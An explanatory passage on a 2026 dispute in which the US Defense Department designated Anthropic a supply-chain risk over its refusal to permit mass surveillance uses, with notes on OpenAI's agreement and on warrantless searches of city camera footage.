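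Governments may also refuse a supplier's limits. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, including one for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department said that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance, which it called illegal, and that a supplier should not dictate how the military uses what it buys. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March.

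OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and, after criticism, added wording that its systems would not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans. The disagreement over "lawful" use also matters for city cameras, though the dispute was not about them. Courts have not settled whether police need a warrant to search a city's video, so a contract that permits every lawful use would currently permit many such searches. The department's objection also has some merit, because a private company's terms are a poor substitute for a law. The company can change them without a vote, and a customer who dislikes them can look for another supplier.
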